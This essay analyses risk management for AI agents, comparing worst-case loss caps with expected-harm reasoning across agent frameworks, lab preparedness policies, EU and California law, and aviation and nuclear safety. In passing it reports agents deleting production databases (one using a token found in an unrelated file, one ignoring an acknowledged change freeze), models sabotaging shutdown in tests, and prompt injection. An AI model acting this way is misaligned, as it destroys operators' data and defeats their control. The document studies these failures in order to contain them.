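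That doesn't follow, because reversing an action doesn't always reverse its harm. The group includes password resets and requests for access. If an attacker poses as an employee and persuades the agent to reset a password, Dayos can reset it again, but it can't recover the data the attacker copied before the next audit. Asking the user to confirm wouldn't help, because the attacker would be the one confirming. Scoring likelihood might have made Dayos more cautious here, because stealing an employee's account is an obvious thing for an attacker to try.

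### Berkeley's profile for agents

In February 2026, the Center for Long-Term Cybersecurity at the University of California, Berkeley, published its Agentic AI Risk-Management Standards Profile. It adapts a general risk framework by the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST) to AI agents.

Organizations following the profile classify each agent's autonomy on a scale from L0, where a person controls everything, to L5, where people only observe. According to a summary by the trade news site PPC Land (2026), agents at L4 and L5 need emergency shutdown, detailed logs and role-based permissions. Automated monitoring is enough for routine actions, but people review anomalies and high-stakes decisions, and a senior committee handles the most critical issues. Severity also determines whether a shutdown is partial or complete.

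An agent's autonomy mostly indicates how likely harm is, since an agent that chooses its own steps is less predictable. Berkeley's researchers acknowledge that many methods of measuring agents' risks are still underdeveloped. They also warn that an agent's overall risk can exceed the combined risks of its individual functions, so an operator who scores each permission separately may miss a dangerous combination. When people can't see enough of an agent's reasoning, the profile recommends treating the agent as untrusted and containing it.

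Stanford Law School's *Kill Switches Don’t Work If the Agent Writes the Policy* calls the profile the most comprehensive public framework for agents but criticizes its controls. The profile suggests that a person review an agent after it has run for a certain time or made a certain number of calls to other software, but by then the agent may already have taken the action that matters. The agent at PocketOS deleted the production database in nine seconds, so a check every ten minutes would not have prevented it.

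Shutdown has a similar weakness, because an agent may already have given tasks to other agents, which can keep running after it stops. The profile itself cites tests in which models sabotaged a shutdown mechanism 79 times out of 100. Stanford Law School's article recommends requiring approval before sensitive actions, capping spending and scope, and checking every action against a list of permitted ones.

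The criticism is right about checks based on running time but exaggerates how much the profile depends on them. PPC Land reports that the profile also calls for least privilege, checks on an agent's plans before it carries them out, and human approval of external communications, all of which can work before harm occurs. The article also faults fixed permission boundaries for assuming that an operator can define an agent's scope in advance, but such boundaries are useful precisely when nobody can predict what the agent will try. The critic is also promoting a rival catalogue of 48 controls. Neither side estimates how much harm each control prevents, so a company with $30,000 to spend would have to compare the controls itself.

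### How developers choose which dangers to track

The developer of a model doesn't know what access its customers will give their agents, so it begins with what the model can do. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) concentrates on severe harm, which it defines as thousands of deaths or grave injuries, or hundreds of billions of dollars in economic damage. OpenAI tracks an ability most closely if the risk it creates passes five tests:

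- There is a plausible way for the ability to lead to severe harm.
- OpenAI can measure the ability.
- The harm would be severe.
- The harm would be new, in that nobody could cause it as easily or on the same scale without advanced AI.
- The harm would be immediate, or impossible to remedy.

None of these tests requires a probability. The first is close to Gardiner's condition that a threat be realistic. Under the framework, OpenAI tracks three kinds of ability: helping people make biological or chemical weapons, carrying out cyberattacks, and speeding up AI research. OpenAI removed persuasion because it didn't fit the criteria, and handles it through other policies.

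OpenAI sets two thresholds for each ability it tracks. A model at the High level could significantly increase an existing danger, so OpenAI must have adequate safeguards before releasing it. A model at the Critical level could create a new kind of danger, so it needs safeguards during development too. OpenAI's Safety Advisory Group considers likelihood when it judges whether the safeguards "sufficiently minimize" the risk. *OpenAI rewrote its Preparedness Framework*, a critique of this version, objects that it is very unclear how much assurance would be enough.

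OpenAI also allows itself to adjust its safeguards if another developer releases an equally dangerous model without comparable protection. This is expected-harm reasoning, because refusing to help an attacker prevents less harm if the attacker can get the same help elsewhere. But one careless developer could then weaken everyone's safeguards. OpenAI says it would adjust its safeguards only if the change didn't meaningfully increase overall risk, and would keep them stronger than the other developer's.

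### When a developer can't rule out a dangerous ability

The thresholds seem to require a clear answer about what a model can do, but tests often don't give one. On 7 August 2026, OpenAI announced in *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) that it could not rule out that its upcoming model Astra had reached the Critical level for cyberattacks. It immediately required monitoring whenever Astra used tools.

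By 18 August, OpenAI had also paused a type of training for two weeks on its latest models intended for release, and put its largest planned training run on hold. OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) attributes the slowdown to the evidence about Astra and the earlier break-in at Hugging Face. On 1 September, OpenAI's *Path to Astra* (2026) confirmed that Astra met the threshold. With the right tools and access, the model could find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and develop ways to exploit them without a person guiding each step.

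If OpenAI had waited for confirmation, it would have applied the stricter requirements 25 days later. A false alarm would have caused some delay and used extra computing power. OpenAI estimates that monitoring adds about 20% to the computing cost of running the monitored models. Treating doubt as a positive result is therefore a form of worst-case reasoning about what the model can do. The company can justify it if missing a danger would be much worse than raising a false alarm.

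Detection can't replace containment. OpenAI aims to issue an alert within 30 minutes after its system picks up concerning activity. For the most serious alerts, staff must pause the activity unless they can establish within another 30 minutes that the alert is false. That may be fast enough to interrupt a long attack, but far too slow to stop a deletion that takes nine seconds. OpenAI therefore also isolates risky work from the internet, so that breaking through one barrier doesn't give a model access to everything.

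OpenAI released Astra on 3 September, two days after confirming that it was Critical. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says the company had significantly strengthened its protections against harmful cyber actions. The framework permits the release of a Critical model because it requires OpenAI to halt development only until it has specified safeguards that meet the Critical standard. But the framework doesn't state what probability of severe harm is acceptable, so outsiders can't use it to check whether Astra's safeguards were strong enough.

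OpenAI plans to revise the framework. OpenAI's *Towards safety cases for frontier AI training*, from late September, argues that a developer should have structured safety documentation before continuing any frontier reinforcement learning run, the type of training OpenAI had paused. Ideally, the documentation would be a safety case, an evidence-based argument that the risk is acceptable, like those in aviation and nuclear power. OpenAI calls that an aspiration because each more capable model may behave in unexpected ways.

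Anthropic and Google DeepMind also start by assessing what their models can do. In May 2025, Anthropic applied stronger protections under its Responsible Scaling Policy to Claude Opus 4 because it couldn't rule out that the model could significantly help people with basic technical training make chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Anthropic rewrote the policy in February 2026 to include regular risk reports, which combine evidence about abilities, threats and safeguards into an overall judgment of risk.

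Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework sets "critical capability levels", at which a model without safeguards could pose a heightened risk of severe harm. Companies that start from severity can still disagree about which dangers are severe enough to track. DeepMind added harmful manipulation in the September 2025 version, five months after OpenAI dropped a similar risk from its own framework.

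### Capability thresholds and risk thresholds

A developer could instead set a risk threshold, which limits how much a model may increase the likelihood of a given harm. In *Risk Thresholds for Frontier AI*, Koessler, Schuett and Anderljung (2024) consider risk thresholds more principled than capability thresholds like OpenAI's, because people care about harm and not abilities, but harder to evaluate reliably.

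Suppose a developer decides that a model may add at most 0.1 percentage points to the annual chance of a cyberattack costing $1 billion. Each year, 100 criminal groups attempt such an attack. Each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of succeeding without the model and a 1 in 20,000 chance with it. If all the groups use the model, the annual chance that at least one succeeds rises from about 0.1% to 0.5%, an increase four times the limit. The developer could release the model only with safeguards that kept at least 75 of the groups from using it successfully.

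This gives the developer a definite standard for its safeguards, which OpenAI's framework lacks. But the standard depends on numbers that nobody knows well. If 1,000 groups were trying instead of 100, the safeguards would have to stop 97.5% of them. The developer can test what its model does far more easily than it can estimate how many criminals might use the model.

Koessler and colleagues therefore recommend using risk thresholds to help set capability thresholds, then basing decisions mainly on the capability thresholds. In the example, the developer would use the calculation to decide which hacking abilities call for strong safeguards, then test for those abilities. They think risk thresholds should have a more direct role if risk estimates become more reliable. They also think regulators have more legitimacy than companies to decide how much risk is acceptable.

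### How the law defines risk

The European Union's AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity, which is similar to expected harm but without a formula. For general-purpose models, the Act also covers systemic risk, which comes from the most capable models and could spread widely enough to affect public health, safety, rights or society as a whole. The Act sets no minimum number of deaths or amount of financial damage for systemic risk. It presumes that a model is among the most capable if its training took more than 10²⁵ computing operations.

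Developers can use a voluntary Code of Practice, published in July 2025, to show that they comply. It covers four main risks: weapons, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation and loss of control over a model. Developers who sign it must estimate the probability and severity of harm, in numbers or in words. They can use a risk matrix, which can rank risks in the wrong order. They also define tiers of risk, mainly by what a model can do, and decide in advance what level of risk is acceptable.

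California's SB 53, the Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act, defines a catastrophic risk as a "foreseeable and material" risk that a model will contribute to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or more than $1 billion in property damage, in a single incident. The incident must also involve certain conduct, such as the model giving expert-level help with a weapon or carrying out a cyberattack without meaningful human oversight. The law sets no numerical probability for "foreseeable and material". It requires large developers to publish a safety framework and follow it, but lets them decide how much risk to accept.

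California's threshold applies to harm "in a single incident," so it leaves out harm that builds up from many small losses. If a model caused 1,000 separate incidents costing $5 million each, the total would be $5 billion, but no single incident would reach the threshold. European regulators could still treat the pattern as a systemic risk if it affected society widely enough.

The EU's duties for general-purpose models began in August 2025, and California's law took effect in January 2026. OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework*, published in May 2026, is its attempt to comply with both. OpenAI estimates the severity and probability of harm from weapons, cyberattacks and loss of control, but is still working out how to assess manipulation. It adds safety margins, and it has treated models, including Astra, as crossing a threshold when it couldn't rule out that they had.

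OpenAI (2026) defines systemic risk to include incidents that cause more than 50 deaths or $1 billion in property losses. It calls the company's Preparedness Framework the "foundation" of its approach, but that framework reserves "severe harm" for losses at least 100 times as large. OpenAI would therefore treat a cyberattack that causes $10 billion in losses as a systemic risk, but not as severe harm under the Preparedness Framework.

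These duties fall on model developers, so they don't determine which safeguard the support company should buy. The AI Act also has rules for "high-risk" uses, such as in hiring or credit decisions. Developers of systems for these uses must first reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then add controls for the remaining risks, and give users the information they need. In November 2025, the European Commission proposed delaying these rules from August 2026 to as late as December 2027.

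### Does a low-risk-only rule give up too much?

The documents agree that severity should determine where the strongest protections go, but they use likelihood in different ways and begin with different steps.

| Rules | What severity decides | Role of likelihood | First step |
|---|---|---|---|
| Australian Signals Directorate and partners | Which actions need human approval | One of three factors for classifying actions | Choose low-risk tasks |
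| IMDA | Where to require approval | Helps decide whether to use an agent and accept the remaining risk | Weigh risks against benefits |
| Berkeley's profile | Who reviews an action and how much to shut down | Reflected in the agent's level of autonomy | Classify autonomy |
| OpenAI's Preparedness Framework | Which abilities to track | Helps decide whether safeguards are enough | Test the model's abilities |
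| EU Code of Practice | Which risks count as systemic | Estimated along with severity | Identify systemic risks |
| SB 53 | Which risks count as catastrophic | "Foreseeable and material", with no number | Write and publish a framework |

IMDA and the six agencies disagree most sharply over the benefits of agents. IMDA weighs them from the start, while the six agencies put containment ahead of efficiency. An operator could object that using agents only for low-risk tasks gives up most of those benefits.

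This could happen with Dayos's requests. Suppose a request in the automated group, such as a password reset, would take an engineer five minutes, while one that needs an engineer's approval, such as diagnosing a failed connection, would take an hour. For every 100 requests, the 60 in the automated group would save five hours of work, and the 30 that need approval would involve 30 hours. If Dayos limited its agent to the automated group, it would keep two-thirds of these 90 requests but only a seventh of the work.

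Whether the complaint holds for the support company depends on the chance of a leak. Suppose its agent saves $600,000 a year in staff costs. If the company halves wrong refunds (A) and removes the agent's permission to delete data (C), it pays $60,000 for the safeguards and expects $110,000 in remaining harm, for a net gain of $430,000. An agent that answered only general questions might do a fifth of the work and save $120,000, with almost no risk. The low-risk rule would therefore cost the company $310,000 a year.

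But if the annual chance of a leak were above about 12%, instead of 2%, the low-risk agent would be the better choice even on expected cost. Seven attempted attacks a year could be enough to raise it that high. The calculation also counts only what a leak would cost the company, and customers would bear some of the harm. The agencies wrote partly for critical infrastructure and defence, where an agent's failure could hurt many people outside the organization that saves money by using it.

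The complaint is weaker if the restriction is temporary. The support company could start the agent on general questions, test whether injected instructions can get it to reveal another customer's data, and then let it open the account of the customer who is writing. The company would give up the extra $310,000 a year only until it had enough evidence to expand the agent's access. The agencies recommend this kind of gradual expansion but let operators decide how much evidence is enough.

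## Can one plan respect both the worst case and the odds?

A company can rule out any plan that could cause losses above some limit, however unlikely, and then use expected harm to choose among the remaining plans. Dayos does something similar when it bars its agent from deploying to production but lets it reset passwords. Aircraft and nuclear regulators have combined worst-case rules with probabilities for decades.

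### How aviation combines them

In August 2024, the US Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) updated *System Safety Assessments* (2024), its safety rule for the systems on large airliners. The agency's guidance for manufacturers, *System Design and Analysis* (2024), sets lower probability limits for worse failures.

| Class of failure | Typical effect | Highest probability per flight hour |
|---|---|---|
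| Minor | Some discomfort for passengers | About 1 in 1,000 |
| Major | Distress, possibly with injuries | About 1 in 100,000 |
| Hazardous | Serious or fatal injuries to a few people | About 1 in 10 million |
| Catastrophic | Two or more deaths, usually with the loss of the airplane | About 1 in 1 billion |

This scale is close to an expected-harm rule. If a hazardous failure killed one passenger and a catastrophic one killed 100, the two limits would allow the same expected number of deaths.

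But the FAA also says that no single failure may cause a catastrophe. A manufacturer can't get around this by showing that a part fails only once in ten billion hours. The FAA makes an exception for failures that any experienced person would agree won't happen, but manufacturers can't use probabilities to argue that a failure qualifies.

A backup helps only if it doesn't fail for the same reason as the part it backs up. If two parts each fail once in 100,000 hours and their failures are independent, the chance that both fail in the same hour is 1 in 10 billion, well within the limit. But if one in 1,000 failures comes from a maintenance mistake that disables both parts, the chance is about 1 in 100 million, ten times the limit. The FAA therefore treats several failures as one unless the manufacturer can show they are independent. By that standard, two filters that use the same AI model to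 check an agent's messages would usually count as one safeguard.

The one-in-a-billion figure began as a rough estimate. In the 1960s, British regulators working on Concorde assumed that severe accidents happened about once in a million flight hours and that faulty systems caused a tenth of them. They set a total limit of 1 in 10 million hours for accidents caused by faulty systems, and later divided it equally among an assumed 100 ways that systems could cause a catastrophe, which gave each a limit of one in a billion flight hours. The FAA has kept the figure because airliners have proved acceptably safe under the combined rules. It warns that meeting the figure is not enough if experience indicates that the failure can happen.

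Sometimes nobody can calculate a probability. Evacuations vary so much that the FAA exempts some emergency equipment, such as emergency lighting, from the probability limits and instead requires particular design features or reliability tests. An operator could treat an agent's rarest failures the same way, by requiring an engineer to show that the agent's credentials can't delete the database.

### What nuclear regulators learned

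US nuclear regulators began with the worst case. In the late 1940s, a government safety committee wanted an empty zone around each reactor, with a radius in miles of 0.01 times the square root of the reactor's power in kilowatts. A 250,000-kilowatt reactor at Hanford, a weapons site in Washington State, needed a five-mile radius. Bartel (2016) recounts in *WASH-1400*, a history for the US Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), that the zones for Hanford's reactors extended beyond the site's borders. The government needed the reactors' plutonium, so the formula soon became unworkable.

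WASH-740, a government study from 1957, calculated alarming consequences for the worst accident at a civilian reactor but gave no realistic probability. Some experts had refused to estimate one because they thought it was unknowable. An unpublished update in 1965 found even worse consequences because reactors had become larger. The government then hired a company to estimate the probability of a catastrophic accident, and its estimates ranged from 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10 quadrillion a year. Officials recognized that these were far too optimistic, and attributed much of the error to how hard it was to account for causes that disable several systems at once.

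WASH-1400, which the NRC published in 1975, was the first full study of both the likelihood and the consequences of reactor accidents. It used fault trees, diagrams of how smaller failures can combine to cause an accident. According to Bartel, the study found that accidents were more likely than experts had expected but that most would do less damage. It also found that small leaks of cooling water mattered more than people had thought, and that the large pipe breaks that had preoccupied designers mattered less.

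In 1978, independent reviewers praised these methods but concluded that the study had understated its uncertainties and dealt poorly with earthquakes, fires and human error. They also criticized the "soothing tones" of the study's summary, according to NRC's *The Reactor Safety Study* (2011). The NRC withdrew its endorsement of the summary in January 1979.

Two months later, a reactor at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania partly melted. A valve stuck open and slowly released cooling water, but the controls indicated that it was closed, and the operators shut down pumps that the reactor needed. Designers had focused mostly on large pipe breaks, which automatic systems could handle. WASH-1400 had warned about small leaks and operator error, but it had studied a different reactor design and had not identified this sequence of events. The melted fuel stayed inside the reactor vessel, and the public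 received no significant dose of radiation.

At Fukushima in 2011, emergency power was available after an earthquake, but a tsunami then disabled it and three reactors melted down. WASH-1400 had identified the loss of both outside and emergency power as an important danger at the American reactors it studied, but it had mostly considered failures that begin inside a plant. Planning for a worst case fails if the real wave is bigger than the one planned for, and multiplying the failure rates of separate generators underestimates the risk of losing them all if one flood can disable every one.

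In 1995, the NRC decided to make more use of probabilities while keeping its older rules and "defense in depth", or several layers of protection. It took the same approach in Part 53, an optional set of licensing rules for new reactors completed in March 2026. Morgan Lewis' *NRC Launches Fresh Licensing Framework for New Reactors* (2026) explains that Part 53 sets a fixed limit on the radiation dose at a plant's boundary for the accidents the plant is designed to withstand. For other accidents, developers must show that the plant has defense in depth and that its overall risk is acceptable.

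The new rules give probabilities a larger role than aviation rules do. The American Action Forum, a US policy institute, says Part 53 departs from the traditional requirement that a reactor's safety functions keep working if any one component fails. Developers gain flexibility, but safety depends more on whether their risk estimates account for a single cause making several components fail.

### The combined rule

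For an AI agent, the simplest combined rule is:

minimize expected harm + cost of safeguards

subject to largest possible loss ≤ cap

Suppose the support company decides that no single incident may cost more than $5 million. It can choose among three safeguards: A halves wrong refunds, B halves the likelihood of a leak, and C removes the agent's permission to delete data.

| Purchase | Cost of safeguards | Remaining expected harm | Total | Largest single loss |
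|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | $0 | $200,000 | $200,000 | $40 million |
| A | $30,000 | $150,000 | $180,000 | $40 million |
| B | $30,000 | $170,000 | $200,000 | $40 million |
| C | $30,000 | $160,000 | $190,000 | $3 million |
| A and C | $60,000 | $110,000 | $170,000 | $3 million |
| A, B and C | $90,000 | $80,000 | $170,000 | $3 million |

With $30,000, the company has to buy C, because neither A nor B meets the cap. It gives up $10,000 a year in expected savings compared with A. With $60,000, it buys C and A, the same pair it would choose by expected harm alone. With another $30,000 it could add B, but B saves only what it costs.

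The cap therefore affects the choice only when money is short. Its exact level also matters little, since any cap from $3 million to just under $40 million leads to the same purchases. With a $2 million cap, C would no longer be enough. The company would also need the limit on how many records the agent can open, which halves the cost of a leak to $1.5 million. If that limit also cost $30,000, it and C would use up a $60,000 budget, leaving nothing for A, and the company's total expected cost would be $190,000 instead of $170,000.

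The combined rule keeps some of the absurdity of a strict worst-case rule, since a company with $30,000 would have to buy C however unlikely it was to lose the database. But the company can see what the cap costs, and with this budget that is at most the $50,000 a year that A would save.

### Capping the maximum or capping the average of the worst years

The company could instead cap its expected shortfall, the average loss in the worst 1% of years. *Risk-Constrained Reinforcement Learning with Percentile Risk Criteria* (2015) describes how to train software by trial and error to minimize expected loss while keeping either expected shortfall or the chance of a large loss below a set level.

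A safeguard that only lowers likelihood can satisfy a cap on expected shortfall, but it can't satisfy a cap on the maximum loss. Suppose an automatic check halves the chance that the agent destroys the database. Leaving out refunds, the company's expected shortfall would be:

| Chance of losing the database before the check | Without the check | With the check | With C |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.01% | $3.4 million | $3.2 million | $3 million |
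| 0.1% | $6.7 million | $4.9 million | $3 million |
| 1% | $40 million | $21.5 million | $3 million |

If the chance is 0.1%, the check brings the company under a $5 million cap, although the agent can still cause a $40 million loss. If the chance is 0.01%, the company meets the cap without doing anything. If it is 1%, the company remains far above the cap even with the check. The engineers think all three figures are possible, so they can't tell whether the check satisfies the cap, but C satisfies it in every case.

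A third option is to cap the chance of a large loss, as *Cantelli Constrained Policy Optimization* (2026) does. If the company allowed a 0.1% annual chance of losing more than $5 million, then under its original estimate it would need no new safeguard. Like value at risk, this cap doesn't account for how far a loss exceeds the limit. *Environmental contours and optimal design* (2020) uses expected shortfall in engineering to account for that excess.

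Capping expected shortfall also has a basis in decision theory. In *Conditional Value-at-Risk Constraint and Loss Aversion Utility Functions*, Andrieu, De Lara and Seck (2009) showed that someone who maximizes expected returns under such a cap behaves as if they were unsure how much losses matter and judged each option by the least favourable of several utility functions. This resembles maxmin expected utility, except that the uncertainty is about how bad the outcomes are instead of how likely they are.

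### Applying the rule

An operator can follow five steps:

1. List everything the agent can reach, and what losing it would cost.
2. Remove or limit any access that could cause a loss above the cap.
3. Rank the remaining safeguards by expected savings per dollar.
4. Vary the probabilities to see whether the order changes.
5. Repeat the process when the model, its tools or its access changes.

The list should include credentials that the agent could find as well as those its operator gave it, since the agent at PocketOS used a token from an unrelated file. Access that could cause damage the operator can't limit, such as access to the whole internet, doesn't meet the cap. The operator could restrict the agent to a short list of websites, but would also have to limit what the agent could do on them.

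The operator also has to check that something enforces each limit. *Bounded Loops* (2026) describes an agent that deleted a production database in July 2025 during a ban on changes. The agent had acknowledged the ban, but nothing stopped it from disobeying. The paper also reports an enforcement defect in its own system that nobody could have detected from outside. It recommends asking which test would fail if someone deleted the code that enforces the limit. If no test would fail, the operator has no evidence that the limit works.

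An agent and the sub-agents it starts need a shared limit on damage. *Bounded Agents* (2026) proposes a damage budget that passes from an agent to any sub-agent it starts, minus whatever the agent has already used. If an agent has used $4,000 of a $10,000 budget, its sub-agent can use at most $6,000. If it starts two sub-agents, they should share that $6,000, or together they could use $12,000.

A limit on each action may still allow too much harm over a whole task, because risk accumulates with every step. *G-CARB* (2026) tested a safeguard that limited the share of harmful steps, using ordinary tasks in which some tool responses contained prompt injections. The safeguard met that limit, but the share of tasks with a harmful event exceeded it. In three of the four reported settings, the share of tasks with a harmful event was as high as with no safeguard. Similarly, the support company's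 $5 million cap could allow two $3 million leaks in one year, which would cost $6 million together.

The operator should rank the remaining safeguards only after it has met the cap, because whatever it buys to meet the cap can change the value of the others. For example, a 48-hour delay on deletions would save the support company about $37,000 a year if it were the only safeguard, but almost nothing once the agent has no permission to delete anything.

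Meeting the cap with C also means the choice between A and B no longer depends on the chance of losing the database, which is the probability the company knows least about. The choice still depends on the chance of a leak. B is worth more than it costs if that chance is above 2% a year, and it ranks above A if the chance is above 3.3%. The company should therefore spend its testing budget on leaks, since it can at least stage attacks.

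### When the agent changes

The FAA expects manufacturers to check how any modification affects their earlier safety analysis, even if the result is one sentence saying that the analysis still applies. *AGENT-RISK* (Zhao, Xu and colleagues, 2026) shows how much operators of AI agents can learn about a change from their existing records.

Their method replays recorded sessions under the new rules. Suppose the support company tightens a filter that scores the risk of each action. If the new filter would have ended a session at the fifth step, the records show what happened before then. But they must also show when any harm occurred, or the company can't tell whether the filter would have prevented it. In one test, the upper limit on harm calculated from the records was up to 2.5 times as high when the timing was left out.

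Records are less useful for a filter that refuses an action and lets the agent try something else, because they can't show what the agent would have tried instead. Zhao and colleagues tested two such filters on an agent that ran computer commands in an isolated environment. A log of 7,200 sessions wasn't enough to decide whether either filter was acceptable, so they restored saved copies of the environment and reran only the sessions that each filter would have interrupted. The reruns led to the same decisions as live tests, with half as many calls to the agent.

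A new model raises the same problem at the first step where it acts differently from the old one, so an operator that plans to change models should save the states it will need for reruns before switching. The method also assumes that nothing else changes and that the agent doesn't behave differently because it knows about the new filter.

### Who sets the cap, and whose losses count?

A company can reasonably choose the cap for its own losses, for example by working out how much it could lose without going bankrupt. It has less reason to choose a strict cap for losses that fall on other people. If the support company set its cap at $50 million, that cap would not affect any of its choices.

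The Breakthrough Institute's *Part 53* raises a similar concern about nuclear licensing. The new rules don't define a single standard of acceptable safety, and they call for developers to propose their own measures of risk. The institute thinks most developers will use established benchmarks anyway, but it would prefer an explicit standard. A regulator doesn't need precise data to set one, since aviation has used the rough Concorde figure for decades.

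Counting other people's losses can change which safeguards meet the cap and how they rank. Suppose a leak would cost the support company $3 million and its customers another $4 million. C alone would leave a possible loss of $7 million, above the $5 million cap. Adding the limit on how many records the agent can open would halve that to $3.5 million and remove $70,000 of expected harm a year, more than A would remove. But customers would get $40,000 of that benefit and the company only $30,000, which is what the limit costs. The company would therefore have no financial reason to buy the limit unless it had to compensate customers for their losses.

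Companies whose agents are connected have a similar problem. In Nagaraj and Lee's model, each company spends too little on prevention because it ignores the attacks that its own weaknesses let through to others, and this shortfall grows the farther an attack can spread.

### Agents that fail together

A cap on each agent's losses doesn't limit the total loss. If a company runs 20 agents that could each lose $3 million, a fault in their shared model could cost the company $60 million.

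Nagaraj and Lee prove that adding more agents doesn't dilute a shared risk. If a shared fault gives every agent a 0.5% annual chance of a $3 million loss, the average loss per agent in the worst 1% of years stays at $1.5 million, however many agents there are. If the losses were independent, this average would fall towards $15,000 as more agents were added.

They also model an attack that spreads from one agent to another. If each agent is connected to an average of four others and the attack has a 30% chance of crossing each connection, a major outbreak in a large fleet reaches about 31% of the agents. If the agents are different enough to reduce that chance to 20%, the attack dies out. Dividing the original fleet into five isolated groups limits an outbreak that starts in one group to about 6% of the fleet, but an attacker who gets into all five can still reach 31%.

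The company could borrow the FAA's approach and apply its cap to all the agents that one cause could affect. To stay below $5 million together, 20 agents on a shared model would each have to risk less than $250,000. If the company could show that two groups of agents had no common cause of failure, it could apply the cap to each group separately. It would have to check for more than a shared model, since agents on different models may still share a password or a database.

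### When the cap blocks valuable work

Suppose the support agent erases personal data when customers ask, and doing this by hand would cost $400,000 a year. Removing the agent's permission to delete data would prevent only $40,000 of expected harm a year, so meeting the cap this way would cost the company a net $360,000 a year. Judged by expected harm alone, removing the permission would be worthwhile only if the chance of losing the database were above 1%, the top of the engineers' range.

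The company should first look for a cheaper way to meet the cap. It could limit the agent to erasing a few customers' records a day, or keep a daily backup on a disconnected disk. If restoring the records from the backup cost $1 million, the largest loss would again be a $3 million leak, and the agent could keep doing the work.

A firm limit can let an agent do more. *A Two-Dimensional Framework for AI Agent Design Patterns* gives the example of OpenAI's Codex, a coding agent that can run without asking for approval because it works in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage it can do. The framework recommends setting limits in several layers, from the files an agent can open to the money it can spend, and looking for the tightest set that still lets the agent do its job.

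If no such arrangement works, the company can raise the cap, give up the work or switch to a cap on expected shortfall. With a $5 million cap on expected shortfall, the agent could keep its permission as long as the chance of losing the database was below about 0.054% a year. The company's best estimate is 0.1%, so it would need a safeguard that cut the chance roughly in half. No affordable test could confirm that the safeguard had worked.
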